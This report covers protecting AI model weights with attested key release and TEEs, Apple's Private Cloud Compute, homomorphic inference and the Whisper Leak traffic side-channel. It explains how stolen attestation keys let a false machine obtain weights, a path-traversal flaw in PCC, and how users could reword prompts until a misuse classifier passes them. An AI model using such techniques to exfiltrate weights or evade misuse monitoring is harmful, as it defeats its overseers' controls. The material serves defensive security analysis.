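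Other companies' AI chips are further behind. A Google representative said at a workshop in October 2025 that the company's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and elsiejang1 found no equivalent to NVIDIA's system in the public documentation for Amazon's Trainium chips. AMD's GPUs have no TEE of their own but can join one through the server's processor. Anthropic and Pattern Labs described a similar arrangement as a fallback for chips without a TEE, but said it might leak data through side channels. A developer that uses several kinds of chip may therefore have to keep its most valuable weights off some of them.

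### How much it slows a language model

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data. Yin and Wang (2026), of the confidential-computing company Phala, measured arithmetic on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed, but the same chip lost 13% to 27% of its throughput when serving language models. They traced most of the loss to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, where each transfer takes a fixed time to set up and transfers must wait for one another. Restoring a conversation's stored calculations to the GPU could take more than twice as long.

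A fixed transfer delay matters less when the GPU has more work to do between transfers. Suppose the link adds 1 millisecond to each token. That is a 10% delay if the model normally needs 10 milliseconds per token, but only 2% if it needs 50. *GPU Confidential Computing*, by mohakchugh, describes a 2024 study of the H100 that fits this pattern. The study found a slowdown of less than 7% for most requests and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

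Training on several GPUs can be far slower, because the GPUs exchange results at every step. Mohakchugh contrasts the 7% with a 2025 study of distributed training on the same class of hardware, in which some runs took about 41 times as long.

Published measurements of the overhead of Blackwell's confidential mode differ widely. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared confidential and ordinary runs on one B200 server and found that inference lost a few percent of throughput when they configured the software correctly. gentic.news reported a 61% loss for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, because confidential mode doesn't support multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once. NVIDIA tested the same model on the B300 and called the overhead "minimal".

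| Test | Hardware | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 2024 study cited by mohakchugh | H100 | Less than 7% slower for most requests |
| Distributed training, 2025 study cited by mohakchugh | Hopper GPUs | Up to about 41 times as long |
| Inference, Khan and colleagues | B200 | A few percent less throughput |
| Inference, Yin and Wang | Blackwell, including B300 | 13% to 27% less throughput |
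| Qwen3.5-397B, gentic.news | Blackwell | 61% loss |
| Qwen3.5-397B, NVIDIA | B300 | "Minimal" |

Software probably explains much of the difference, since NVIDIA has been working with the makers of serving programs to reduce the number of small operations that confidential mode slows down. A customer should still test its own set-up before buying hardware. A workload that needs 100 ordinary servers would need 115 to 137 in confidential mode by Yin and Wang's figures, and 257 if the 61% loss applied.

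Most of this evidence is recent. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, wrote in June that nearly all earlier public tests had used a single Hopper GPU. They believed their Blackwell benchmarks were the first, although Yin and Wang's paper is dated a month earlier.

### How the key reaches the right machine

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open format for stating the terms on which a customer's machine may unlock a model. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released it as a developer preview in September 2026, along with a Python library and a set of tests. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that existing systems protect the customer from the model, whereas WCM "protects the model from the customer".

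The manifest identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The most important condition is a list of approved measurements. A measurement is a hash that identifies the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that two parties sign the manifest: the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, the service that releases the key. A customer who wanted to copy the model would be an unsuitable custodian, because the broker can release the key. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature on the weights.

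When the customer starts the model, the exchange goes like this:

1. The serving software starts inside a TEE on the customer's server and asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The software creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The processor signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the software and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
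4. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to a trusted chip maker's certificate, that nobody has revoked the keys, that the challenge is the one it just issued and that the measurement is on the approved list.
5. The broker "seals" the model's data key, which means encrypting it so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it. The serving software receives the data key and decrypts the weights.

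The challenge stops the customer from recording a good statement, changing the software and then sending the same statement again. The customer could also forward a statement from a compliant machine to try to obtain the data key on another one, but the temporary key ensures that only the compliant machine can read the answer.

The broker also needs its own record of which manifest applies to the model. Otherwise the customer could write a new manifest that approves more software, sign it and submit it.

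### When the check fails, and when permission ends

If anything doesn't match, the broker doesn't send the key. Siddique showed this with a small software example. The broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement, then refused a request with a different measurement, reporting that the measurement wasn't on the list.

The broker would also withhold the key after a harmless change. Installing a security fix may change the software's measurement, and the model then won't start until the builder and custodian approve the new version. If somebody discovers a serious flaw when they are unavailable, the customer may have to choose between running the flawed version and shutting the model down.

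If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the TEE won't stop anyone from using it. The builder therefore has to review the whole serving program for ways to get the weights or the key out.

WCM also lets the builder withdraw permission. The serving software has to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it can't, the standard requires it to stop answering requests and wipe its key. If the interval is 24 hours and the builder withdraws permission one hour after a renewal, the model can keep running for another 23 hours. Hourly renewals would shorten that to less than an hour, but a broker outage of more than an hour could then shut down every customer's model.

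Wiping the data key doesn't protect weights that are still in GPU memory, so the software has to erase them as well. Siddique warns that a Python program's record of having wiped a key doesn't prove that the memory is empty. The software also needs a reliable clock, because the customer controls the server's ordinary clock and could postpone the deadline by setting it back.

Withdrawal can stop a working installation and prevent new ones from starting, but it can't recall weights or a data key that the customer has already copied.

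### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. This is evidence that the protocol works with real attestation hardware, but it doesn't test the protocol against a hostile owner, since Azure and Google had no reason to attack the demonstration.

The company also reports that two independent builds of its library produced identical output across 5,948 files. This result does not rule out a design flaw, because both builds would share it.

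Anyone can run the public test suite. It has 91 cases in four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases from first to fourth. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules that apply while the model is running, and models derived from the original. All 91 passed when Siddique ran them.

These tests check the program's logic with made-up evidence, including synthetic certificates, and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE's introductory example runs the broker and the model's side in the same ordinary Python process, so a developer can watch the exchange succeed without a TEE. Siddique describes the results as a self-test, not an independent certification. A builder still has to test the exact hardware it plans to use.

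### A cloud provider's version

Corvex (2026), a company that rents out GPU servers, announced a similar service in March. A model builder sends encrypted weights to Corvex's servers and controls the key. The builder checks an attestation of the host's hardware and software before releasing the key, so a host with the wrong configuration never receives it. The service uses Intel TDX with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, and protects the key in transit with ML-KEM, a method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

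The main technical difference is that Corvex sells a finished service on its own machines, whereas WCM is a format that any builder, broker or data centre could adopt. Corvex also says it decrypts the weights only in the GPU's memory. If so, an attacker who taps the server's main memory would find less.

Some of Corvex's claims are too strong. It describes the GPU's memory as encrypted by the hardware, which contradicts elsiejang1's account of the H100. Its co-chief executive, Seth Demsey, calls the protection "a certainty", but it holds only if nobody can forge the attestation.

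Larger providers have offered the necessary hardware for longer. Microsoft made confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs generally available in September 2024 and recommended them for small and medium-sized models (Hande, 2024, *General Availability*).

A developer that rents from Corvex or Microsoft mainly has to worry about the provider and its employees. With WCM, the machine may belong to the customer, who has a reason to copy the model and is free to open the server's case.

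### How researchers stole an attestation key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the keys behind attestation. They inserted a device called an interposer between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

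The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An intruder on the internet has neither at the start, but the server's owner has both.

The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can't read the value but can tell when it appears again. The researchers watched an Intel processor produce a single attestation signature and worked out the secret key from the pattern of repeated values.

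A fresh nonce for each write, as in AES-GCM, would hide the repetition. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version had to protect up to 1 TB. Storing an 8-byte nonce and an 8-byte integrity tag for every 64-byte block of memory would require another 250 GB for 1 TB of data.

The Intel machine had all its security updates, and Intel's trust service gave it the best available status, "UpToDate". With the stolen key, the team could create its own attestation keys and sign any statement, on any computer.

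On AMD's newest servers, the researchers recovered a signing key from the encryption library OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide ciphertext from a device attached to the memory. The timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists AMD attestation keys among those stolen, but Chuang and colleagues describe stealing attestation keys only from Intel.

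TEE.fail came out weeks after two similar attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). These were WireTap, by many of the same researchers, and Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to work on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
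| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX, and got past AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Less than $1,000 | Recovered an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 | Recovered an Intel attestation key that also works for TDX, and other signing keys from AMD servers |

(SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines.)

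### Why a false machine passes every check

With a stolen attestation key, a customer could ask the broker for the data key from an ordinary computer with no TEE.

| The broker's check | What the false machine sends |
|---|---|
| Is the challenge fresh? | The challenge the broker has just issued |
| Is the software approved? | The approved measurement, copied from the manifest |
| Did a genuine processor sign the statement? | A valid signature made with the stolen key |
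| Has anyone revoked the key? | A key that nobody has reported stolen |
| Is there a genuine GPU? | Evidence from a GPU in another computer |
| Who should receive the data key? | The attacker's own temporary public key |

Every answer looks right, so the broker encrypts the data key for the attacker. Help Net Security points out the same limit in WCM. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the decrypted weights keep working whatever the broker does later.

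The researchers defeated the GPU check without stealing a key from NVIDIA, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The GPU's signature shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip exists somewhere, but the broker relies on the processor's TEE to confirm that the chip is in the same server. If the processor's statement is false, the broker has no evidence that it is. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security company CENSUS, examined the same connection between processor and GPU by testing whether attestation could cover an Intel processor and an H100 together on Google Cloud.

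Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on dstack, Phala's tool for running programs under TDX. They showed that two applications built with it, including a front end for a language model, could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. They also attacked BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month as part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system.

Protecting only the attestation key wouldn't solve the problem. On Secret Network, a system for private contracts, the team ignored attestation and took a server's private key from its protected memory. That key gave them the master key for the whole network. A customer might similarly try to take a model's data key from an honest server after the broker released it.

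### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks. Neither planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor already in use, couldn't change how its memory encryption works.

This is a fair answer for a public cloud. A large provider controls who enters its buildings, and customers mainly want protection from hackers, other customers and administrators working remotely. An employee could still smuggle in an interposer, but would have to shut down a server and open it without being noticed. The chip makers had also stated the limit before TEE.fail came out.

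The answer is much weaker where the customer owns the machine. NVIDIA says its reference design protects the model from "the infrastructure, data owner and platform operator", but its threat-model documentation lists physical attack among the remaining risks. Both statements can be true only if the owner never attaches equipment to the server. A developer that trusts the owner not to do this might be willing to rely on a contract instead.

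RAND anticipated this problem by requiring TEEs at level 4 to resist physical attack, and noted in 2024 that GPU implementations at the time did not. A WCM installation in a customer's own data centre would therefore fall short of level 4 unless something else protected the hardware.

Attested key release is still much better than sending readable weights. A dishonest employee of the customer can no longer copy the model with a single command, and an outside hacker who takes over the host computer can't simply read it from memory. The customer would have to plan a theft that requires specialist skills and is hard to explain as a mistake. That is probably enough protection for a specialised model worth a few hundred thousand dollars and run by a bank, but it isn't enough for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train, when the equipment needed to steal it costs less than $1,000 and the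 customer might be a foreign government.

### What changed in 2026

TEEs can also be attacked without added hardware. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host interfere with a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD could fix StackWarp with an update. The attestation includes the processor's firmware version, so a broker can refuse machines that haven't installed the update, but it has no equivalent test for an interposer.

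Chuang and colleagues expect the problem described in TEE.fail to last for the foreseeable future. The lasting solution is a processor with better memory encryption, but they say researchers have yet to find a method that works with very large memories. Meanwhile, some operators of cryptocurrency systems have started to check where a server is as well as what it runs. One method confirms that the hardware belongs to a known cloud. A stricter one releases keys only to individually listed processors in secure buildings.

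A list of approved processors would greatly improve WCM, because a customer would have to attack an approved machine to steal the weights. Without the list, the customer could buy any suitable Intel server, take as long as needed to steal its attestation key, and use that key to request the weights.

But in the case WCM was designed for, the approved machine may be in the customer's own building. A location check would then pass even though the customer can open the server. The list gives real protection only if the developer puts the approved servers somewhere the customer can't reach alone, such as a locked cage that needs both companies' keys, or a data centre run by a third party that neither company controls.

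## Encrypting prompts to the server that answers them: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attested hardware can protect users as well as model owners. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness sends the question to a company's servers, and on most services the company can read it.

### Where a provider can read a prompt

On an ordinary service, TLS usually ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. The provider can read the prompt from that point on.

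Staff can end up with users' prompts even if nobody intends to spy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system of that name in 2024, gives examples. A load balancer may record thousands of whole requests while engineers look for a fault. A software update may start logging prompts, and nobody outside the company would know. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may accidentally copy users' data, and a criminal with that administrator's login could copy it deliberately.

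Most services also save conversations so that users can return to them. The provider normally encrypts them on its servers and holds the keys itself, which helps against a stolen disk but not against a court order. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit.

A stronger option is end-to-end encryption, in which only the user's devices have the key. According to AI Directory, Apple says it keeps Siri's conversation logs on the user's device and in iCloud storage encrypted this way. But a chatbot processes the conversation again before each reply, so the device has to send the earlier messages back to a server that can decrypt them.

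### How a request reaches the server

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that the device decides in the background when to use PCC and has no setting to use only local models. In the paper's tests, a Mac rewrote text locally but sent emails to PCC for summarising.

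A request goes through these steps:

1. The device shows Apple that it is eligible and gets an anonymous token, which it exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens.
2. A load balancer offers the device a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person to a compromised machine.
3. The device checks each server's attestation against a public log of Apple's software releases and rejects any server whose software isn't listed.
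4. The device encrypts the prompt and wraps the data key with the public keys of the servers that passed.
5. The request travels through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.
6. Apple's gateway checks a one-time token. One of the chosen servers then decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

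The tokens depend on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a number without seeing it. Apple has an RSA key with a modulus N, a public exponent e and a private exponent d. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple m·r^e (mod N). Apple raises this to the power d, which gives m^d·r. The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m.

With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a token of 5 and an r of 2, Apple receives 7 and returns 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check it by confirming that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the token 5 turns up later, Apple can tell that it signed the token but not for whom, since the 7 could have come from almost any token with a different r.

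### How the server is supposed to forget

Apple built PCC's servers without remote logins, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, so only a fixed set of measurements can leave them. The software deletes a request's data after sending the answer and periodically recycles the memory it used. Each time the server's security chip restarts, it makes a new key for the disk and never saves it, so anything left on the disk from before the restart becomes unreadable.

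That last measure is the only cryptographic one. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no protocol can force a server to delete a prompt it has read. The user therefore depends on Apple's software to delete it.

### What outsiders can inspect, and what they found

Apple promises to publish the compiled software for every production release within 90 days of listing it in the log. Researchers can run nearly the same software on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Apple has also published source code for some components and rewards people who find flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. A device accepts a release once it is in the log, so a bad release might handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

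Outsiders also can't rebuild the source code and get the same program, as they can with most Debian packages. Dittmar's team therefore studied the compiled software on Apple devices and tested the live service. The service followed the published protocol, with some exceptions. The team could use a "one-time" token two to five times. Apple's source code checks the longer-lived token's signature, but the live servers accepted a token whose signature the team had overwritten with zeros. These flaws didn't expose any prompts, but they show that reading the source code isn't enough to know how the service behaves. Apple thanked the team and clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks.

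A more serious flaw affected how PCC servers start up. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry (unrelated to the GPU hashing system of the same name), explains that the start-up program unpacked archives without checking the file names inside them. A name with repeated "../" could place a file outside the intended folder, with full administrator rights. The program could check each archive against a hash, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

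The researcher used this to turn on a logging service and send its output to an outside server. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs included the app that made each request, the length of the prompt and the response time. The report doesn't mention any prompt text. Attestation wouldn't have revealed the attack, because it covered the approved software but not the configuration files on the server's writable disk.

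Apple paid a $150,000 reward and fixed the flaw. The researcher had tested it only in the research environment. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), says an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network.

Even perfect attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show whether it keeps users' data. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026), using two photo-processing programs on their own test system. Both programs were on the approved list and returned identical images for 27 photographs. One also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, from which the researchers could reconstruct the 64 × 64 pixel version it had processed almost perfectly. They don't accuse Apple of doing this. On the real PCC, someone could find such a program by studying the published software, but this depends on somebody looking, and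 compiled code is hard to read.

Users still have to trust Apple, which certifies the servers, signs their software and writes the code on the phone that checks them. They must also trust the relay company not to share internet addresses with Apple. The log mainly prevents Apple from secretly giving one user's phone a different list of approved software. If Apple approved a release that spied on users, the log would contain permanent evidence of it.

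### Google's models and Google's data centres

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* described the system's extension to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs for the most demanding tasks. According to The Next Web, the rebuilt Siri uses a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters on those servers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple also continues to use its own servers.

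Google supplies the machines and much of the technology behind the models, but Apple still approves the software, and its devices send prompts only to machines running that software.

The new servers use Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail defeated by stealing an attestation key. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud server in the system, so a key stolen from a server bought elsewhere shouldn't be enough to impersonate one. For the components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Someone inside Google could still try to tamper with a listed server but couldn't choose whose requests it received. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

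### Who could still read a prompt

Two similar services appeared in 2025. Google's Private AI Compute runs features for its Pixel phones, and WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages and helps people write them. Both use attested servers and hide the user's IP address.

| Service | Who can read a prompt in normal operation | Who could expose it through dishonesty or a mistake |
|---|---|---|
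| Ordinary chatbot | The provider's systems and authorised staff | The provider, or anyone with a stolen staff login |
| PCC on Apple's servers | Only the attested software | Apple |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Only the attested software | Apple, or Google and the chip makers together with a failure of Apple's checks |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Only the attested software | Google, which writes the software and runs the data centres |
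| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Only the attested software | Meta, which writes the software, or the makers of the protected chips |

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, has proposed a four-level scale for such services. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), level 0 relies mainly on the provider's policies, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and supply-chain tampering. The scale favours Apple's design, but it separates promises from protections that outsiders can check.

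Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to offer an equivalent for its ordinary chatbot. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs describes how such a system could work, and OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to let users encrypt ChatGPT messages on their own devices.

### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server with plaintext. A simplified version shows the idea. The user picks a secret number, 1009, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it:

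- 4 becomes 4 + 57 × 1009 = 57,517
- 5 becomes 5 + 83 × 1009 = 83,752

A server with the model weights 3 and 2 calculates 3 × 57,517 + 2 × 83,752 = 340,055. The user divides this by 1009 and keeps the remainder, 22, which is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. The server does the calculation without learning 4, 5 or 22.

This version is easy to break, so real systems also add a small random error to each ciphertext. The errors grow with each calculation and would eventually make the ciphertext decrypt to the wrong answer. Before that happens, the server has to "bootstrap" the ciphertext, a slow operation that reduces the error enough to allow more calculations. The server also has to replace functions such as exponentials with approximations that use only addition and multiplication.

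Bootstrapping takes up most of the computing time. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, on one H100. Each new token took 544 seconds, of which roughly 395 went to 1,072 bootstraps of about 0.37 seconds each. Their server also chose each token without decrypting it, so the user could go offline until the answer was ready. In most other systems, the user's device has to decrypt the model's output and choose every token.

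The fastest results come from having the server compute less on encrypted data. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) encrypted only the last 128 tokens of an input of up to 4,096. Their system took 33 seconds per output token for Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs, so a 300-token answer would take 2.75 hours. In later slides, they report 1 second per token on newer GPUs but don't explain how they measured it.

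The latest timings for reading a fully private prompt are those for TurboFHE (You and colleagues, November 2026). Eight workstation GPUs took 21.6 seconds, slightly less than eight H100s, and a single workstation GPU took 85.3 seconds. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) estimates that encrypted inference is still about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. That may be acceptable for a short medical question that can wait overnight, but not for a chat.

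### Private prompts and misuse

Providers also read prompts to catch people who use their models for crimes such as hacking, and they look for patterns across accounts, for example to detect distillation. A service that can't read prompts or link them to a user loses most of this information. With homomorphic encryption, even an automatic misuse check would produce a result that only the user could decrypt.

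In a TEE, the provider can run a classifier (a program that labels prompts harmless or suspicious) alongside the model. If the classifier only blocks requests, nobody has to read them, but an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until it passes. The classifier could instead send suspicious conversations to human reviewers. Under a similar plan from 2025, OpenAI's automated systems would pass only the most serious cases to a small team.

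False alarms make this difficult. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would send reviewers 95 real cases and about 100,000 innocent ones. Users would also want to inspect the classifier, in case it secretly flagged political opinions, but publishing it would let attackers practise evading it. An outside auditor could inspect it privately, though users would then have to trust the auditor.

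Another approach limits how much an anonymous user can do. Apple's servers receive the longer-lived token inside each encrypted request, so Apple could later block an abuser's token without learning the person's name. Apple already limits use. Dittmar's team could make about 1,000 requests a day with one token, though as few as 400 sometimes triggered a block of one to two months. But they also got six tokens from a single device before reaching a limit, and because the servers didn't check the tokens' signatures, an abuser might get around a future block.

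The right balance between privacy and monitoring probably depends on the model. A model that summarises emails gives a criminal little help, so strong privacy adds little risk. People can already run open-weight models on their own computers without monitoring, so a provider gains most from monitoring models with more dangerous abilities than those. It could offer private inference for its weaker models and monitor the strongest. This would badly serve a lawyer who needs the strongest model for a confidential case, unless the provider agreed to replace monitoring with identity checks and a contract.

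## What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals: the Whisper Leak experiment

Private inference can hide a prompt from the company running the model, but the answer still has to cross a network. Anyone along the route can see the size and arrival time of each encrypted message, which can be enough to guess what a chatbot conversation is about.

### Why a streamed answer leaks

TLS keeps text secret, but its usual ciphers produce exactly as many bytes of ciphertext as there were of plaintext. TLS then adds a fixed number of bytes for the tag and headers, so an eavesdropper who knows that number can calculate the size of the original:

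size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + constant

An ordinary web page reveals only a limited number of sizes to an eavesdropper, such as one for the text and one for each picture, though these are sometimes enough to recognise a known page. A chatbot's answer reveals much more, because the model writes it one token at a time and many services send ("stream") each token as soon as it is ready. A 300-token answer can reveal 300 sizes and the 299 time gaps between them.

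Suppose a service sends each token in its own message, adds 100 bytes of fixed packaging, and splits "I have an itchy rash" into five tokens, each after the first including the space before it. The eavesdropper sees messages of 101, 105, 103, 106 and 105 bytes and subtracts 100 from each to get the token lengths. Some services send the whole answer so far with each new token, so the eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from that of the next.

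### Turning token lengths back into text

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, were the first to reconstruct answers this way. Of the 16 AI services they examined, 11 leaked token lengths and three more possibly did.

Lengths alone leave too many possible sentences. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so "She has a ____ and a _____" can be completed in about 796,000 ways. To narrow these down, the team trained a language model on about 550,000 GPT-4 answers to translate lengths into sentences. A one-character token is almost always a punctuation mark, which shows roughly where sentences end. One copy of the model predicted the first sentence, and a second predicted each later sentence using the previous prediction as context.

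In a test on 10,000 answers, the attack got the topic of the opening sentence right 55% of the time and reconstructed 29% of these sentences almost exactly. For entire answers, the rates were 38% and 5%. Opening sentences are easier to reconstruct because chatbots tend to begin in the same few ways. The paper's summary gives the opening-sentence figures as if they applied to entire answers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives slightly lower figures for the same work, at 53% and 27%.

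The criterion for success was also loose. The team counted a guess as correct if its similarity score exceeded 0.5. When the attack guessed "sleep patterns" for a sentence about alcohol harming "liver function", the guess scored 0.66 and counted as correct. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but would be wrong about the specific health problem.

On live traffic, the attack succeeded on 36% to 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT in a browser and 30% to 41% of those from Microsoft's Copilot, even though the team had trained it only on GPT-4's answers. The rate fell to 18% for OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, which sent tokens in pairs.

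Weiss and colleagues proposed adding random padding, grouping tokens or sending the complete answer at once. In March 2024, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began adding a string of random length to each streamed token.

### The Whisper Leak experiment

Grouping tokens makes it hard to reconstruct sentences, but an eavesdropper may only want to know whether someone is discussing a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this, using 28 models from major providers. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, and only had to record the traffic, not decrypt or alter it.

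The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Are there any circumstances where money laundering is legal?", and sent each version to each chatbot 100 times. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that providers wouldn't answer repeated questions from a cache, which would have changed the timing.

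They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and arrival times: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order; and DistilBERT, a small language model adapted to read sizes and times instead of words. They used 80 versions of the question for training and the other 20 for testing.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic, and recall is the share of conversations on that topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% only if the classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above all the others.

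In the paper's table, the best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, though the text gives 17. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%. For most models, sizes alone worked about as well as sizes and timing together. No classifier using timing alone scored above 86%.

The test was easier than real surveillance in one respect. Many of the 100 questions were close variations on "Is money laundering illegal?", while the background questions covered topics as different as rainbows and job interviews. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a classifier could separate questions about money laundering from questions about a related topic such as tax evasion.

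### When the topic is rare

An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic has the same problem with false alarms as a provider looking for rare misuse. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, and a classifier catches half of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 10,000 conversations, it will flag about ten innocent ones and, on average, half a guilty one:

precision = 0.5 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 4.8%

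To be right even half the time, the classifier could wrongly flag only one innocent conversation in 20,000.

McDonald and Bar Or report much better results at the same ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier's precision was 100% when it caught 20% of target conversations. When it caught 50%, precision was still 100% for eight of those models but dropped to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

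*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement, acknowledges that these are projections. A precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, and the test seems to have been small. Four models have the same precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which a single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce. That is a fifth of the 11,716, so the researchers probably tested on only that share. A classifier with the 0.1% error rate from the example would have about a one in ten chance of raising no false alarms in 2,340 conversations.

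It is unlikely that all eight models had such a high error rate and performed well only by chance. But showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 background conversations without a false alarm. The attack clearly works in the laboratory, but no one has yet proven that it would produce almost no false alarms across a whole country's traffic.

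An eavesdropper could identify people more reliably by watching several conversations from each user. Suppose one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, and the classifier from the example flags both of the two conversations it sees from one user. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that this user regularly asks about the topic is about 96%. The mistakes may not be independent, because a bank employee who often asks about financial rules could trigger the same false alarm every time.

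More data also helps the attacker. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, and all three classifiers improved as they trained on more of them.

### What the defences cost

The researchers tried three defences, testing padding on real traffic and simulating the other two on recorded traffic. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect.

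| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More bandwidth |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in bursts |
| Injected fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding hides the length of each token but leaves the timing unchanged, and over a long answer the random additions partly average out. Injecting extra packets disturbs both sizes and timing without delaying the text. When the attack used only packet sizes, injection reduced its score for xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 90% to 72% but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

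Grouping worked much better on most other models than on GPT-4o-mini. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, groups of five reach the user every tenth of a second, which few people would mind. At ten tokens a second, they would arrive every half second. Services that already grouped their tokens were still vulnerable. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack scored 99% on them.

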